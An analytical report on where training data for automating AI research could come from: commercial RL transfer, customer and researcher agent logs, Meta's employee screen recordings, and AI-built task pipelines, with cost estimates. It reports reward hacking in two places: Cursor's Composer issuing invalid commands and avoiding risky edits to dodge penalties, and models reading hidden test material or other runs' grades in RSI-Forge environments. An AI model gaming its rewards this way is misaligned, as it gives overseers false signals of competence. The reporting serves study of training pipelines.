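Training models on mathematics is cheap because the answers are easy to check, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether it improves coding. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics improved by an average of 4.8% on coding tests, and models trained on code improved by 15.4% on mathematics. But *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics often made coding worse. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics had almost no effect on coding or science questions, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The direction of transfer also varies. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several answers, and practice on mathematics helped with code but practice on code did little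 for mathematics.

Pretraining may explain part of this disagreement. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models in six domains. Mathematics, code and science all benefited from training in other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with training in the same domain. The paper attributes this to pretraining, which teaches models a lot about the first three domains, so almost any reinforcement learning helps them use that knowledge. The results of *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) fit this explanation, since training on mathematics improved code and vice versa, but mostly on problems that the model could already solve fairly often. In *Breaking Barriers*, training on mathematics or code gave no average gain on questions that depend on specialised knowledge.

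If this is right, commercial training will help least with the skills AI research needs most. Pretraining data contains plenty about software but very little about running the largest experiments or rejecting weak ideas, and training on spreadsheet tasks can't bring out knowledge that models never acquired.

The most important number for an estimate is how many research tasks a given amount of commercial training replaces. A company could measure this by training one copy of a model on commercial tasks and other copies on increasing numbers of research tasks. For example, if commercial training raises the score on unseen research tasks from 20% to 30%, and training on 500 research tasks does the same, the commercial training replaces 500 research tasks (all numbers are assumptions). In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) did roughly the research-task half of this experiment by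 fine-tuning small models on about 17,000 recorded attempts at machine learning tasks. Scores on MLGym rose by 6% to 9%, and their largest model's score on a similar benchmark rose from 0.13 to 0.42 out of 1. The comparison still requires running the same tests on models trained for commercial work.

### The debate over generalisation

People who sell training data and environments report some transfer, but not enough to rely on. In Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026), Chetan Rane, who runs product for agents and reinforcement learning environments at Scale AI, says there is proof of "some amount of generalization" but also "fundamental limitations". The founder of a company that makes such environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Both work for companies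 that would sell fewer tasks if models generalised better.

Reed quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who based a similar view on what AI companies buy. Patel argued that if these companies expected models to generalise well, they would not need to build in economically valuable skills one at a time. Reed adds that Mechanize describes an environment as a week of one engineer's work to fix one observed failure.

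This is good evidence that transfer is incomplete, but not of how incomplete it is. Suppose 1,000 tasks at $2,000 each give a model a skill three months before general training would have (all three figures are assumptions). A company with billions of dollars in sales would pay the $2 million even if general training would later have taught most of the skill at no extra cost, so its purchases could look much the same whether transfer was 10% or 60%.

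The main evidence on the other side is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Statisticians measure this by finding the single score per model that accounts for the most variation in benchmark results. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), that score accounts for 79% of the variation among frontier models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 90% for 19 models on five. These results suggest that most scores depend on a general ability. If so, commercial training that raises this ability would also make models better at research.

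But scores can rise together without any transfer. If every company bought more coding and mathematics tasks each year, newer models would be better at both even if practising one didn't help with the other. Companies do train for many tests at once. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says that making data that closely resembles popular benchmarks is a common job at AI laboratories. The scores also show signs of specialisation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis that found a second pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

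*TasteVal* is more relevant evidence because it tests a research skill that companies may not yet train for directly. It measures how much computing power a model's chosen experiments need to match an expert's result. Since December 2025, efficiency on this test has doubled with every 4.6 points models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *TasteVal* suggests that the improvement may be a by-product of general progress. If so, models learn part of the skill of designing experiments without training aimed at it. Outsiders can't be sure, though, because AI companies keep their own research tasks confidential.

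The same tests also show limits to the research skill that models gain from commercial training. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. One of the strongest models rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could easily mistake a lucky result for a real improvement. The tests also didn't measure the ability to choose a research problem, because every task supplied one.

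Interconnects doubts that practice at coding teaches the kind of judgement that led someone to try training GPT-3. It argues that AI researchers solve the domains they concentrate on and seldom solve others by accident. One exception is the open model Tülu 3, which also improved at mathematics after training on a small set of instruction-following examples, a result Interconnects calls a lucky find. On this evidence, an analyst can reasonably credit commercial training with most of a model's skill at careful engineering, some of its skill at designing experiments with a clear score, and very little of its skill at deciding what to work on.

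### What customers pay for

How much commercial training teaches AI research also depends on which tasks AI companies buy, and customers' needs may steer those purchases away from research. Barber and Denain's interviewees named enterprise workflows as a major area of growth. These are office tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One founder expected this area to "explode" in 2026 because AI companies look for work that is valuable and easy to measure. An expense report is easier to measure than a research plan because it has a correct total.

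Computing costs favour office work too. At the rates assumed earlier, one use of a research task costs $10,720, nearly all of it for experiments, while an office task of the same length costs $480. For the same money, a company can train on 22 office tasks and sell the result. Companies must also divide the same checking staff between office and research tasks. Interconnects expects most of the computing power at leading laboratories to go to fairly predictable improvements in the next model, which leaves less for research tasks whose benefit is uncertain.

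Companies are also making different choices. Rane told Kantrowitz that some are concentrating on coding, others on business customers and others on consumers. Suppose that a coding task replaces 0.2 research tasks and an office task replaces 0.05 (both assumptions). A company that buys 8,000 coding tasks and 2,000 office tasks earns a credit of

8,000 × 0.2 + 2,000 × 0.05 = 1,700 research tasks

If the proportions are reversed, the credit is only 800. An analyst should therefore work out the credit for each company separately and update it when the company changes its priorities.

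But AI companies don't choose training tasks only by what customers will pay for. Reed observes that the industry has increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research, in the hope that automated research will bring other abilities later. A company with that plan has a reason to pay for research tasks that no customer wants. If its office products sell well, it may also find those tasks easier to fund.

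## Recorded work of customers and researchers

An AI company that sells a coding agent can also train on records of its customers' sessions, which show what the customer asked for, what the agent did and whether the customer kept the result. Other firms sell records of their own work, and the AI company's researchers create more every day. People do this work for reasons other than producing training data, so the records can be much cheaper than purpose-built tasks. How much a company saves depends on which records it may use and how much preparation they need.

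### Training on customers' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains at least two of its models on customers' reactions. The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. According to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor turns the reactions into scores. In a simplified version of its formula, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, its expected score is

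0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

This kind of reinforcement learning works properly only on actions taken by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to customers before it can collect data for the next training step, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the improvement came almost entirely from leaving out bad ones.

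*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains Composer, its agent for longer coding tasks, in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts customers' responses into scores, adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version before releasing it. In a comparison on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, and the signal is so noisy that each step needs a large batch of data. Jackson and colleagues still value the signal from real users because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer.

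Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid commands, so Composer began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Similarly, an agent penalized whenever a researcher corrected it might propose only safe experiments.

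Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result. Feedback on research can take much longer, since an idea that looks good in a small model may fail months later in a large one.

### Which sessions a company may use

Anthropic and GitHub both train on some individual customers' sessions and exclude business customers. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page for Claude Code, its coding agent, the company trains on sessions from Free, Pro and Max plans when the customer has the training setting switched on. It doesn't train generative models on code or prompts received under its commercial terms, which cover Team and Enterprise plans and the API, the service through which other software calls the model. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* also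 exempts its education product and customers who reach the models through platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use consumers' conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, whatever the customer's setting.

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained AI on interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot, from users on individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) who haven't opted out, as it announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Copilot Business and Enterprise are exempt. The data include prompts, outputs, pieces of code, filenames, repository structure and feedback, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. GitHub can share the data with its owner, Microsoft, but not with outside AI companies. GitHub's chief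 product officer said that tests with data from Microsoft employees had already raised the rate at which users accept suggestions.

Some employers also restrict individual plans. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* prohibits staff from using a personal Copilot plan on the university's code unless they switch off training and get written approval first.

A rough calculation shows what is left. Suppose a provider handles 1 million coding sessions a day, 30% come from individuals who allow training, and 1% of those involve training or testing a machine learning model (all assumptions):

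1,000,000 × 30% × 1% = 3,000 sessions a day, or about 1.1 million a year

That is a large number of records, but most would show students, hobbyists and independent programmers working with small models. Companies that train large models are likely to have business contracts. The sessions could therefore add a lot of data on building and debugging, but almost nothing on running the largest experiments.

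Forethought says that promising never to train on a customer's data is the winning sales pitch to businesses today, but thinks it may not last. If AI became valuable enough, an AI company could pay a firm more for its records than the firm expects to earn in future profits. Or it could train a model on the records for that firm's exclusive use. The second deal would do little for AI research, because the AI company couldn't use what the model learned in its own work.

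### Buying repositories and work records

Companies that sell training data spend "huge amounts of money" on other firms' code repositories, ChinaTalk reported in November 2026. They turn old bug fixes in that code into tasks, much as others do with public code on GitHub. Models are less likely to have already seen the fixes in private code.

The cost per task depends on how many fixes pass checking. Suppose a seller pays $200,000 for a repository with 20,000 changes. The public pipeline that Kourabi and Patel described turned 4.7% of proposed changes into tasks. At that rate, the repository would yield 940 tasks at about $210 each. If 30% of those were broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, each sound task would cost about $300. This is near the bottom of the usual price range, but it excludes the cost of paying people to run the pipeline. A repository from a company that trains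 models might also include training scripts, settings and logs, but the seller would need the right to pass them on.

Buyers also want records of people working. Huxiu describes the founder of a profitable Chinese AI application who asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice on where models were heading. The friend suggested selling the application's user data instead, and the prices tempted the founder. At the 1,000 to 3,000 yuan that sellers ask for one record of a user's actions, an order of 10,000 records costs 10 million to 30 million yuan. A model development team told Huxiu that 10,000 to 100,000 good enough examples can make a model fairly capable in some narrow fields. Buying that many records would cost

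10,000 × 1,000 yuan = 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million

100,000 × 3,000 yuan = 300 million yuan, or about $43 million

at an assumed 7 yuan to the dollar. At the 10,000 yuan that a complete work scenario can fetch, the range would be $14 million to $143 million. These prices are for ordinary office work and application use. Records of frontier research would presumably cost more, if any company agreed to sell them.

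Some sellers look for the records of whole companies that have closed. Huxiu reports that one Chinese supplier, Humanlaya, wants those of bankrupt firms that had about 100 people at their peak. Emails, chats and business records contain clues to how such a company worked, but a model can't practise on an archive. The supplier has to rebuild the ticketing system, the internal messages and the links between them in a simulated environment where the model's actions have consequences. It must then hire people to explain decisions, because old records show what employees did but seldom fully explain why. Huxiu remarks that failed AI start-ups are easy to find. But many of them probably built products on other companies' models, and if so, their archives would contain little about training large models.

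The number of records sold can also overstate how much a buyer has gained. According to Huxiu, an AI company that buys 100,000 records may rework them into 300,000. The extra versions may help a model learn a skill more thoroughly, but they can't add coverage, and suppliers have to find new material for the next order.

### Agent use by OpenAI's researchers

The companies that do frontier AI research have the most records of it. The volume is growing quickly because researchers now give much of their work to agents. OpenAI reports that Codex, its coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens generated within the company each week. An agent's commands and results are already text, so they take less work to prepare for training than a video of someone's screen.

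OpenAI published two sets of figures on its researchers' agent use in 2026. The dollar amounts are what that use would cost at customer prices.

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median researcher's use per day | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Use per day at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays (8 hours of running time) | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day |

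Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the October workday figure and reports an elevenfold increase since May. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the same report, adds that by mid-October over two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16.

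The figure of 3.1 is per working day, while 5.7 is per calendar day. With 250 working days a year, 5.7 per calendar day is equivalent to 5.7 × 365 ÷ 250, or about 8.3 per working day. Agent use therefore grew by a factor of about 2.7 in roughly two months, rather than the 1.8 given by the unadjusted figures.

OpenAI doesn't give the size of its research staff in these figures. If we assume 1,000 people, the October rate gives

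5.7 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 2.1 million agent-workdays a year

The August rate gives 3.1 × 250 × 1,000, or 775,000. Both totals would double if there were 2,000 staff instead of 1,000. Neither measures how much work the agents finished, because an agent that repeats the same failed command all day counts as much as one that solves the problem. OpenAI also counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as "researchers".

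Agents may be capturing some knowledge that researchers used to pass on in conversation. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help also fell. If researchers now take those questions to Codex, the discussions are recorded in logs. But high-level planning is still a minimal share of what the agents write, so the logs probably contain far more about fixing experiments than about which projects should get chips.

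### What a correction can teach

The most useful parts of these logs may be the points where a researcher steps in. OpenAI found at least one intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In the loss-jump example, suppose an agent proposes to lower the learning rate and restart the run. The researcher stops it and writes, "Replay the last batch on another machine first." The log now contains the situation, a poor action, a better one and a hint of the reason. The company could train a model to imitate the researcher's instruction, or to prefer it to the agent's proposal. It could also save the run's state at that moment and build a task from it, with a grader that checks whether the model tests for a faulty chip before changing any settings.

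A rejection without a reason is much less informative. The researcher may have closed the session because the agent made a mistake, or because they needed the chips for something else. Asking researchers for a one-line reason would help, but it would take up their time.

Corrections about the choice of project are likely to be rare. Assume four sessions per agent-workday, a correction with a stated reason in 5% of sessions, and 1% of those corrections about which experiment or project to pursue:

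2.1 million × 4 × 5% × 1% = 4,200 corrections a year

If 20 such corrections teach a model as much as one purpose-built task, which is a guess, the corrections in the logs would replace 210 tasks. In the earlier example, the company bought 830 tasks for choosing an idea to scale up, at $40,000 each, so the logs would save it about $8.4 million. If the share were 0.1% instead of 1%, the saving would be $840,000. An analyst with access to the logs could measure the share by reading a sample.

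No AI laboratory appears to have stated publicly that it trains on its researchers' agent logs. OpenAI's September report gives detailed statistics from the logs but doesn't mention training on them. The company uses an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, how long a person would have needed and whether a researcher intervened, and it leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. A company preparing to train on its logs could use the same labels to choose the data.

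Meta has come closer to describing such a plan. In a memo quoted in iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that agents should automatically "see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better next time. He was writing about work across the company and did not explain how Meta would train the agents.

### Meta's recordings of employees' screens

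Agent logs don't record the work people do without an agent. For example, a researcher might compare two loss curves, reread an old report and then cancel an experiment. A screen recording would capture those steps.

The best-documented programme of this kind was Meta's Model Capability Initiative, which recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US employees' computers and took occasional screenshots. It was meant to improve the models' basic computer skills. Meta told staff that its models were already good at research and coding but struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The recordings might have included research work, since the programme began in Meta's AI unit, but Meta didn't say it was trying to capture research judgement.

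Meta announced the programme to employees in April 2026 and at first gave them no way to opt out. More than 1,800 signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were helping to train their replacements. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. Later that month, an engineer found that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. It was still suspended two months later, and Meta said participation would be optional if it returned.

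Little evidence shows whether the recordings were useful. NDTV reports that a Meta manager said in July that the company had not used them to train its latest models, while Bosworth told staff that month that the recordings had been more useful than expected. Meta has not explained what it did with them. Bosworth had been defending the programme against critics, so his remark is weak evidence without results to support it.

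The law was a secondary obstacle. TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’* notes that US employers generally need only tell staff about such recording, whereas European rules are much stricter. Security is a problem almost everywhere, including for bought data. Huxiu reports that Mercor suffered a 4-terabyte data leak and a class action, after which Meta suspended work with it. For a laboratory, the harm from a leaked archive of its research could outweigh the value of the training. Removing passwords and personal details before storage reduces the risk, but a recording of a confidential experiment is still confidential with the names removed.

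### From a record to something a model can learn from

Most records have no reliable score. Cursor can check whether a programmer kept an edit, but a researcher may keep an analysis for weeks before finding a mistake in it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that work by OpenAI's agents that looks complete can still need substantial correction. A company could wait and add later results to each session's record, such as whether a change from the session went into the main training run and still helped at full size. By then, especially if the project was long, the company would probably be training a newer model, and the record would show the actions of an old one.

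A record also shows only one way of doing the task. To use it for reinforcement learning, the company has to restore the code, data and saved model from the start of the session, write a grader and let a model make its own attempts. If nobody saved the starting state, the record can only be used to train a model to imitate it.

Models trained to imitate engineers also copy their habits, including wasteful ones such as lowering the learning rate after every jump in the loss. Records become outdated too, when new training methods make some of the old fixes irrelevant.

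Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to agents, and OpenAI cautioned that this might partly explain the rise in its agents' success rates. If researchers delegate mainly the tasks they expect agents to do well, the logs will mostly record work that models need little help with. Keeping only successful sessions makes this worse. In a hypothetical example, researchers delegate 800 routine tasks and 200 hard ones, and the agents succeed at 90% of the routine tasks and 20% of the hard ones. The company then keeps 720 routine sessions and 40 hard ones, so the share of hard tasks falls from 20% to about 5%. Failed sessions that a researcher later fixed are therefore worth keeping, as long as the record includes the fix.

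### How quickly recordings could become useful

Forethought gives an optimistic estimate of how fast people could gather recordings. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras, and within four months AI would have about 300 years of experience:

1,000 people × 4 months ÷ 12 ≈ 333 years

Forethought's estimate of four months is for jobs across the economy after a software intelligence explosion. It assumes that AI would by then learn from about as little data as people need, or less. Current models need much more. Applying the estimate to AI research would assume that this research had already been automated. Forethought gives no timetable for recording researchers' screens before that point.

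The amount of recorded work also depends on the number of people. If only 50 researchers in the world have managed the largest training runs (an assumption), recording all of them for four months would yield about 17 years of experience. However many people take part, a four-month recording can't cover a whole six-month project, so the recordings would include the middle of many projects but few complete ones.

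Reed expects the process to be much slower, and in Transformer gives the example of the chipmaker TSMC. Even if every TSMC employee wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, Reed suspects it would take months of data just to begin, the first round would fail, and engineers would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed thinks delays like these could add several years. McIntyre, whose company sells purpose-built environments, similarly expects recordings of experts to be too unstructured for current training methods to use as they are.

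The disagreement arises partly because each side has different stages and kinds of work in mind. Making chips involves physical skills that a screen recording would miss, whereas most AI research happens on computers. The delay from a failed first round would depend on whether the work had to be recorded again. Suppose recording takes four months, and cleaning the data, training on it and testing the model take two more. Three rounds would take 18 months if each needed new recordings, but 10 months if the original recordings were good and only the processing failed. Asking people to narrate their work from the start would make the shorter total more likely, because the reasons for a decision are the hardest thing to add later.

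Meta's experience supports Reed on the practical delays. The company stopped its programme over privacy and security about two months after announcing it, before showing any result. Cursor's experience suggests shorter delays, since a company with a working system can go from customers' reactions to a new model in five hours. But Cursor learns from short interactions that it already collects as text, and a laboratory's agent logs are far more like those than like video. An analyst could reasonably expect agent logs to help with debugging and running experiments within months, and screen recordings to take a year or more to help much with choosing what to work on.

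## Having AI build the tasks

Recordings can't supply every kind of practice, and expert-built tasks cost thousands of dollars each. A third option is to have AI models build the tasks. By late 2026, several research groups had published pipelines in which AI agents and checking programs turn software projects, datasets or papers into graded tasks with little human help. Each task costs between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. But many are broken, too easy or too hard, which raises the cost per usable task.

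### From source material to a graded task

Most pipelines follow similar steps. For the loss jump, a model might propose a task in which an agent must find out why a small language model's training went wrong. The model then builds the environment by writing the training script, planting a block of corrupted text in the data, and writing the instruction and the grader. Next, a program runs all of this. If the script crashes or the grader returns no score, the model reads the error message and tries again. After several failures, the pipeline drops the task.

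A task that runs may still be impossible, so a thorough pipeline also checks that a solution exists. In this case, it can remove the corrupted block and confirm that the loss falls normally. It then has a model attempt the task several times and discards the task if the pass rate is too high or too low. Finally, it may collect trajectories for another model to imitate.

### Breaking software on purpose

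Tasks are cheapest to build for ordinary programming. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) added bugs to 128 public Python projects that already had working tests. A simple program made some of the bugs by deleting a loop or changing an operator. Language models wrote others by rewriting a function badly or undoing an old fix. About half of the candidate bugs made at least one passing test fail, and only those could become tasks. For each task, the original code serves as a known solution and the failing test as the grader.

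The 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 in model use and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. That price includes written descriptions for only about 10,000 bugs, at 2.54 cents each. Adding descriptions for the other 40,000, and the labour at an assumed $100 an hour, gives

($1,360 + 40,000 × $0.0254 + 20 × $100) ÷ 50,137 ≈ $0.09 per task

Collecting successful trajectories cost far more than building the tasks. Yang and colleagues had stronger models make 17,906 attempts, capped at $2 each, so the attempts cost up to about $35,800 in total. The models succeeded 36% of the time. Training a model with 32 billion weights on 5,016 of the successful trajectories raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 33.4 percentage points, to 40.2%.

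These tasks are cheap because programmers have already written the tests. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a larger pipeline that starts with 6 million pull requests from 23,000 projects and selects 1 million of them for agents to turn into tasks. Some of these pull requests have no suitable test, so an agent writes one, and the quality of the grader depends on the agent.

### Machine learning tasks from public datasets

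Machine learning projects rarely come with a test that shows whether the research is good. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 propose 1,000 research topics, write a task for each and name a dataset. The pipeline looked for each dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share data and models, and dropped 86 topics for which it found no valid dataset. For the other 914, GPT-5 wrote a starting program and a grader, then tried the task. After an error, it randomly either repaired its code or started again, because repair alone tended to preserve a flawed design. Of the 1,000 topics, 555 produced working tasks.

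Cai and colleagues aimed for 256 attempts by GPT-5 at each task. Many failed for technical reasons, leaving about 34,000 trajectories, an average of 61 per task. They kept 17,000 for the training that raised small models' MLGym scores by 6% to 9%. Keeping only attempts that beat the starting program worked better than keeping everything. They also removed trajectories longer than 32,768 tokens, about 35% of the total. This suited the small models but discarded the longest research attempts.

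"Verified" here means that the task runs and returns a score, which doesn't guarantee that anyone can improve on the starting program. GPT-5 consistently improved on it in 175 tasks, sometimes in 185, and never in 195. If a company trained GPT-5 with a simple pass mark at the starting program's score, only the 185 tasks where it sometimes improved, a third of the total, would be likely to produce both passes and failures. Some of the 195 may be hard and others broken, and failed attempts alone don't show which are which.

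The trajectories don't have to come from a leading model. When the open model Qwen3-32B made the attempts instead, two small models trained on them improved by about 3%, but their scores varied so much between repeated tests that the gain could be due to chance.

### Research tasks from papers

A paper gives a pipeline more material than a topic does, because it already contains a question, a method and a measured result. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. An author agent builds the task, the starting program and the grader. A reproducer agent implements the paper's method from the paper and the instructions, without seeing the author agent's solution. Its implementation must beat the starting program, so this step is an automated version of the blind solve. A reviewer agent checks each stage and sends faulty work back.

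Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, screened 10,800 papers and found 2,117 suitable. They started building tasks from 213 of these and accepted 180, 79% of which had needed repairs. Only 6 of the 180 are about machine learning, because the project covers 18 fields. They did not train a model on the tasks.

Each accepted task took a median of 170 million tokens to build. This sounds expensive, but 99.6% of the input was text that the model had already processed and the provider had stored in a cache, which costs much less. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5.5's prices per million tokens as $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. Wang and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 5, but at GPT-5.5's prices, and assuming that 1% of the tokens were output, one task costs

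167.6 × $0.50 + 0.7 × $5 + 1.7 × $30 ≈ $140

An analyst who priced all the input as new would get about $890, more than six times as much.

In *Scientist World*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) focused on AI research and built 1,000 environments with no human review. They started with 124,816 papers from a fourteen-month period and selected high-quality ones that needed little computing power. Builder agents then went through each selected paper in nine passes, using models from four families so that one model could catch another's mistakes. In 37% of the environments, later passes rejected earlier work at least once.

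On average, an environment took 51 million input tokens, 231,000 output tokens and 2.3 GPU-hours. At the same prices, that costs about $40 with the same share of cached input, or $270 with no caching. The median environment needed only 28 million input tokens and 0.4 GPU-hours. Multiplying the median by 1,000 would badly underestimate the total, because a few papers cost far more than the rest.

Lu and colleagues estimate that about 1,500 suitable papers appear each month. At $40 each, converting them all would cost $60,000 and could yield about ten times as many tasks as the 148 in the public collections counted earlier. But most of the tasks would involve small experiments. One environment, for example, shrinks a paper's image recognition experiment by using a version of the ImageNet dataset with 50 categories.

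Lu and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion weights to propose research ideas. It first imitated 1,000 examples from stronger models' attempts, then trained by reinforcement learning on 1,500 ideas that already had measured results, so the training needed no new experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol then tested the model's ideas by carrying them out on ten papers outside the training set. On a scale where 0 means matching the paper's method and 100 is the typical size of frontier models' scores, the model's median score rose from 41 to 84 after imitation and to 106 after reinforcement learning. This suggests AI-built tasks can teach some of the skill of designing methods, though the test covered only ten papers and each paper supplied the problem.

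Reproducing a known result may also teach research habits. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) hid figures in 100 papers and asked an agent to recreate each one by running the experiment, with one hour and one-seventh of a GPU. This produced 310 tasks, 242 of them for training. Falck and colleagues inspected every task by hand and removed poor ones, so the process wasn't fully automatic. The trained model has 27 billion weights and directs GPT-5.5's coding agent. On papers from fields outside its training, it scored 8% higher on average than GPT-5.5 working alone and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8.

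### When checking is easier than solving

A model can build a task that it can't reliably solve, because it often has information that the model attempting the task doesn't, such as the location of a bug it planted. A published paper gives the builder a similar advantage, even when the answer is a plan that no program can test.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, extracted a research goal from each of 6,872 machine learning papers, along with a rubric of ten requirements for a good plan. One goal is to improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. Its rubric requires, among other things, that the method explore a wide range of uses and include a way to decide when to stop revising. The model in training is given only the goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words. An unchanged copy of the same model, which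 is no more capable but has the rubric, then grades the plan.

Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans the model wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and judged 84% of the rubric items necessary. When Goel and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate plans that another model had summarised from the papers, the share of rubric items it satisfied fell from 12% to 3%. Reinforcement learning with the rubrics raised the share to as much as 30%.

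Checking loses its advantage when the only real test is to run the experiment, because grading then takes as much computing power as the research and the result is just as noisy. Rubrics avoid running the experiment but are a weaker check. A plan with a better approach than the paper's may lose points for leaving out what the paper did. Even a panel of three frontier models agreed only modestly with the experts about which plan was better, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

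The choice of project is the hardest to check, because a company would have to run the rejected ideas as well as the chosen one.

### Gradual help or a sudden threshold

In the 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argued that AI progress was unlikely to jump once models could build good environments for themselves, though some people expected it to. Models can help people build mediocre environments well before they can build high-quality ones on their own, so the benefit should grow gradually. Greenblatt guessed that a new kind of high-quality environment takes an engineer a few days. On that guess, a model building one alone would need to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take people 24 hours, which Greenblatt expected in perhaps three years, around 2028.

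The evidence from 2026 supports the gradual part of this argument, as the human share of the work has shrunk in stages. In 2025, Yang and colleagues spent about eight minutes per software project checking the installation and the test output. Falck and colleagues still looked at every task in August 2026, but Lu and colleagues looked at none in November.

The timing is harder to judge. Pipelines that build research tasks with no human review arrived about two years before Greenblatt's date, but their tasks may not be what Greenblatt meant by high quality. OpenAI's agents succeed unaided at only 29% of the work of building training and evaluation environments. The published experiments train small models, often on trajectories from much stronger ones, so they can't show whether AI-built tasks have sped up progress at the frontier.

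### How AI-built tasks fail

A pipeline can produce many tasks from very few ideas. Zhou and colleagues made their 848 training tasks from 60 Kaggle-style contests, or about 14 from each. More than half ask the agent to classify something, and nearly half use images. An AI agent also invents the rule behind each dataset. In one example, the severity of road damage in a picture depends on the proportion of pixels that lie on an edge. A model could become good at guessing such rules without getting better at research. Its scores would then keep rising on new tasks from the same pipeline but not on tasks from elsewhere. The models did improve on real contests, but the number of source contests is a better guide to the training's coverage than the number of tasks.

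A grader may also have the same weaknesses as the model it trains. In the experiment with research plans, the grades the model received from a copy of itself rose throughout training. Grades from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped keeping pace after about 120 steps, and Goel and colleagues chose the version from step 100. Even so, experts preferred that version's plans on feasibility only 36% of the time, because it added needless complexity that the grader failed to penalise. Regrading a sample with a stronger model reveals the problem, but a company training the strongest model has to have people regrade it instead.

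AI reviewers can overrate tasks. Wang and colleagues had human experts and AI judges rate 90 environments from 1 to 5. The experts gave an average of 3.1 for whether a task would remain challenging after one good idea, while the AI judges gave 4.0. The gap may be partly because only the experts saw how well models had done on the tasks.

Many AI-built tasks are easy to game at first. In the same project, 37% of the repairs dealt with ways to raise the score without doing the intended work, and 66% dealt with checks that could not detect the failure they were meant to catch. Even after the repairs, when four models worked on 120 of the finished environments, a model accessed hidden test material or another run's graded results in 22 of 480 cases. Leaving out these cases barely changed the models' median scores. In reinforcement learning, though, a model can learn to use even a rare trick more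 often, so a sudden rise in scores is a reason to read the transcripts.

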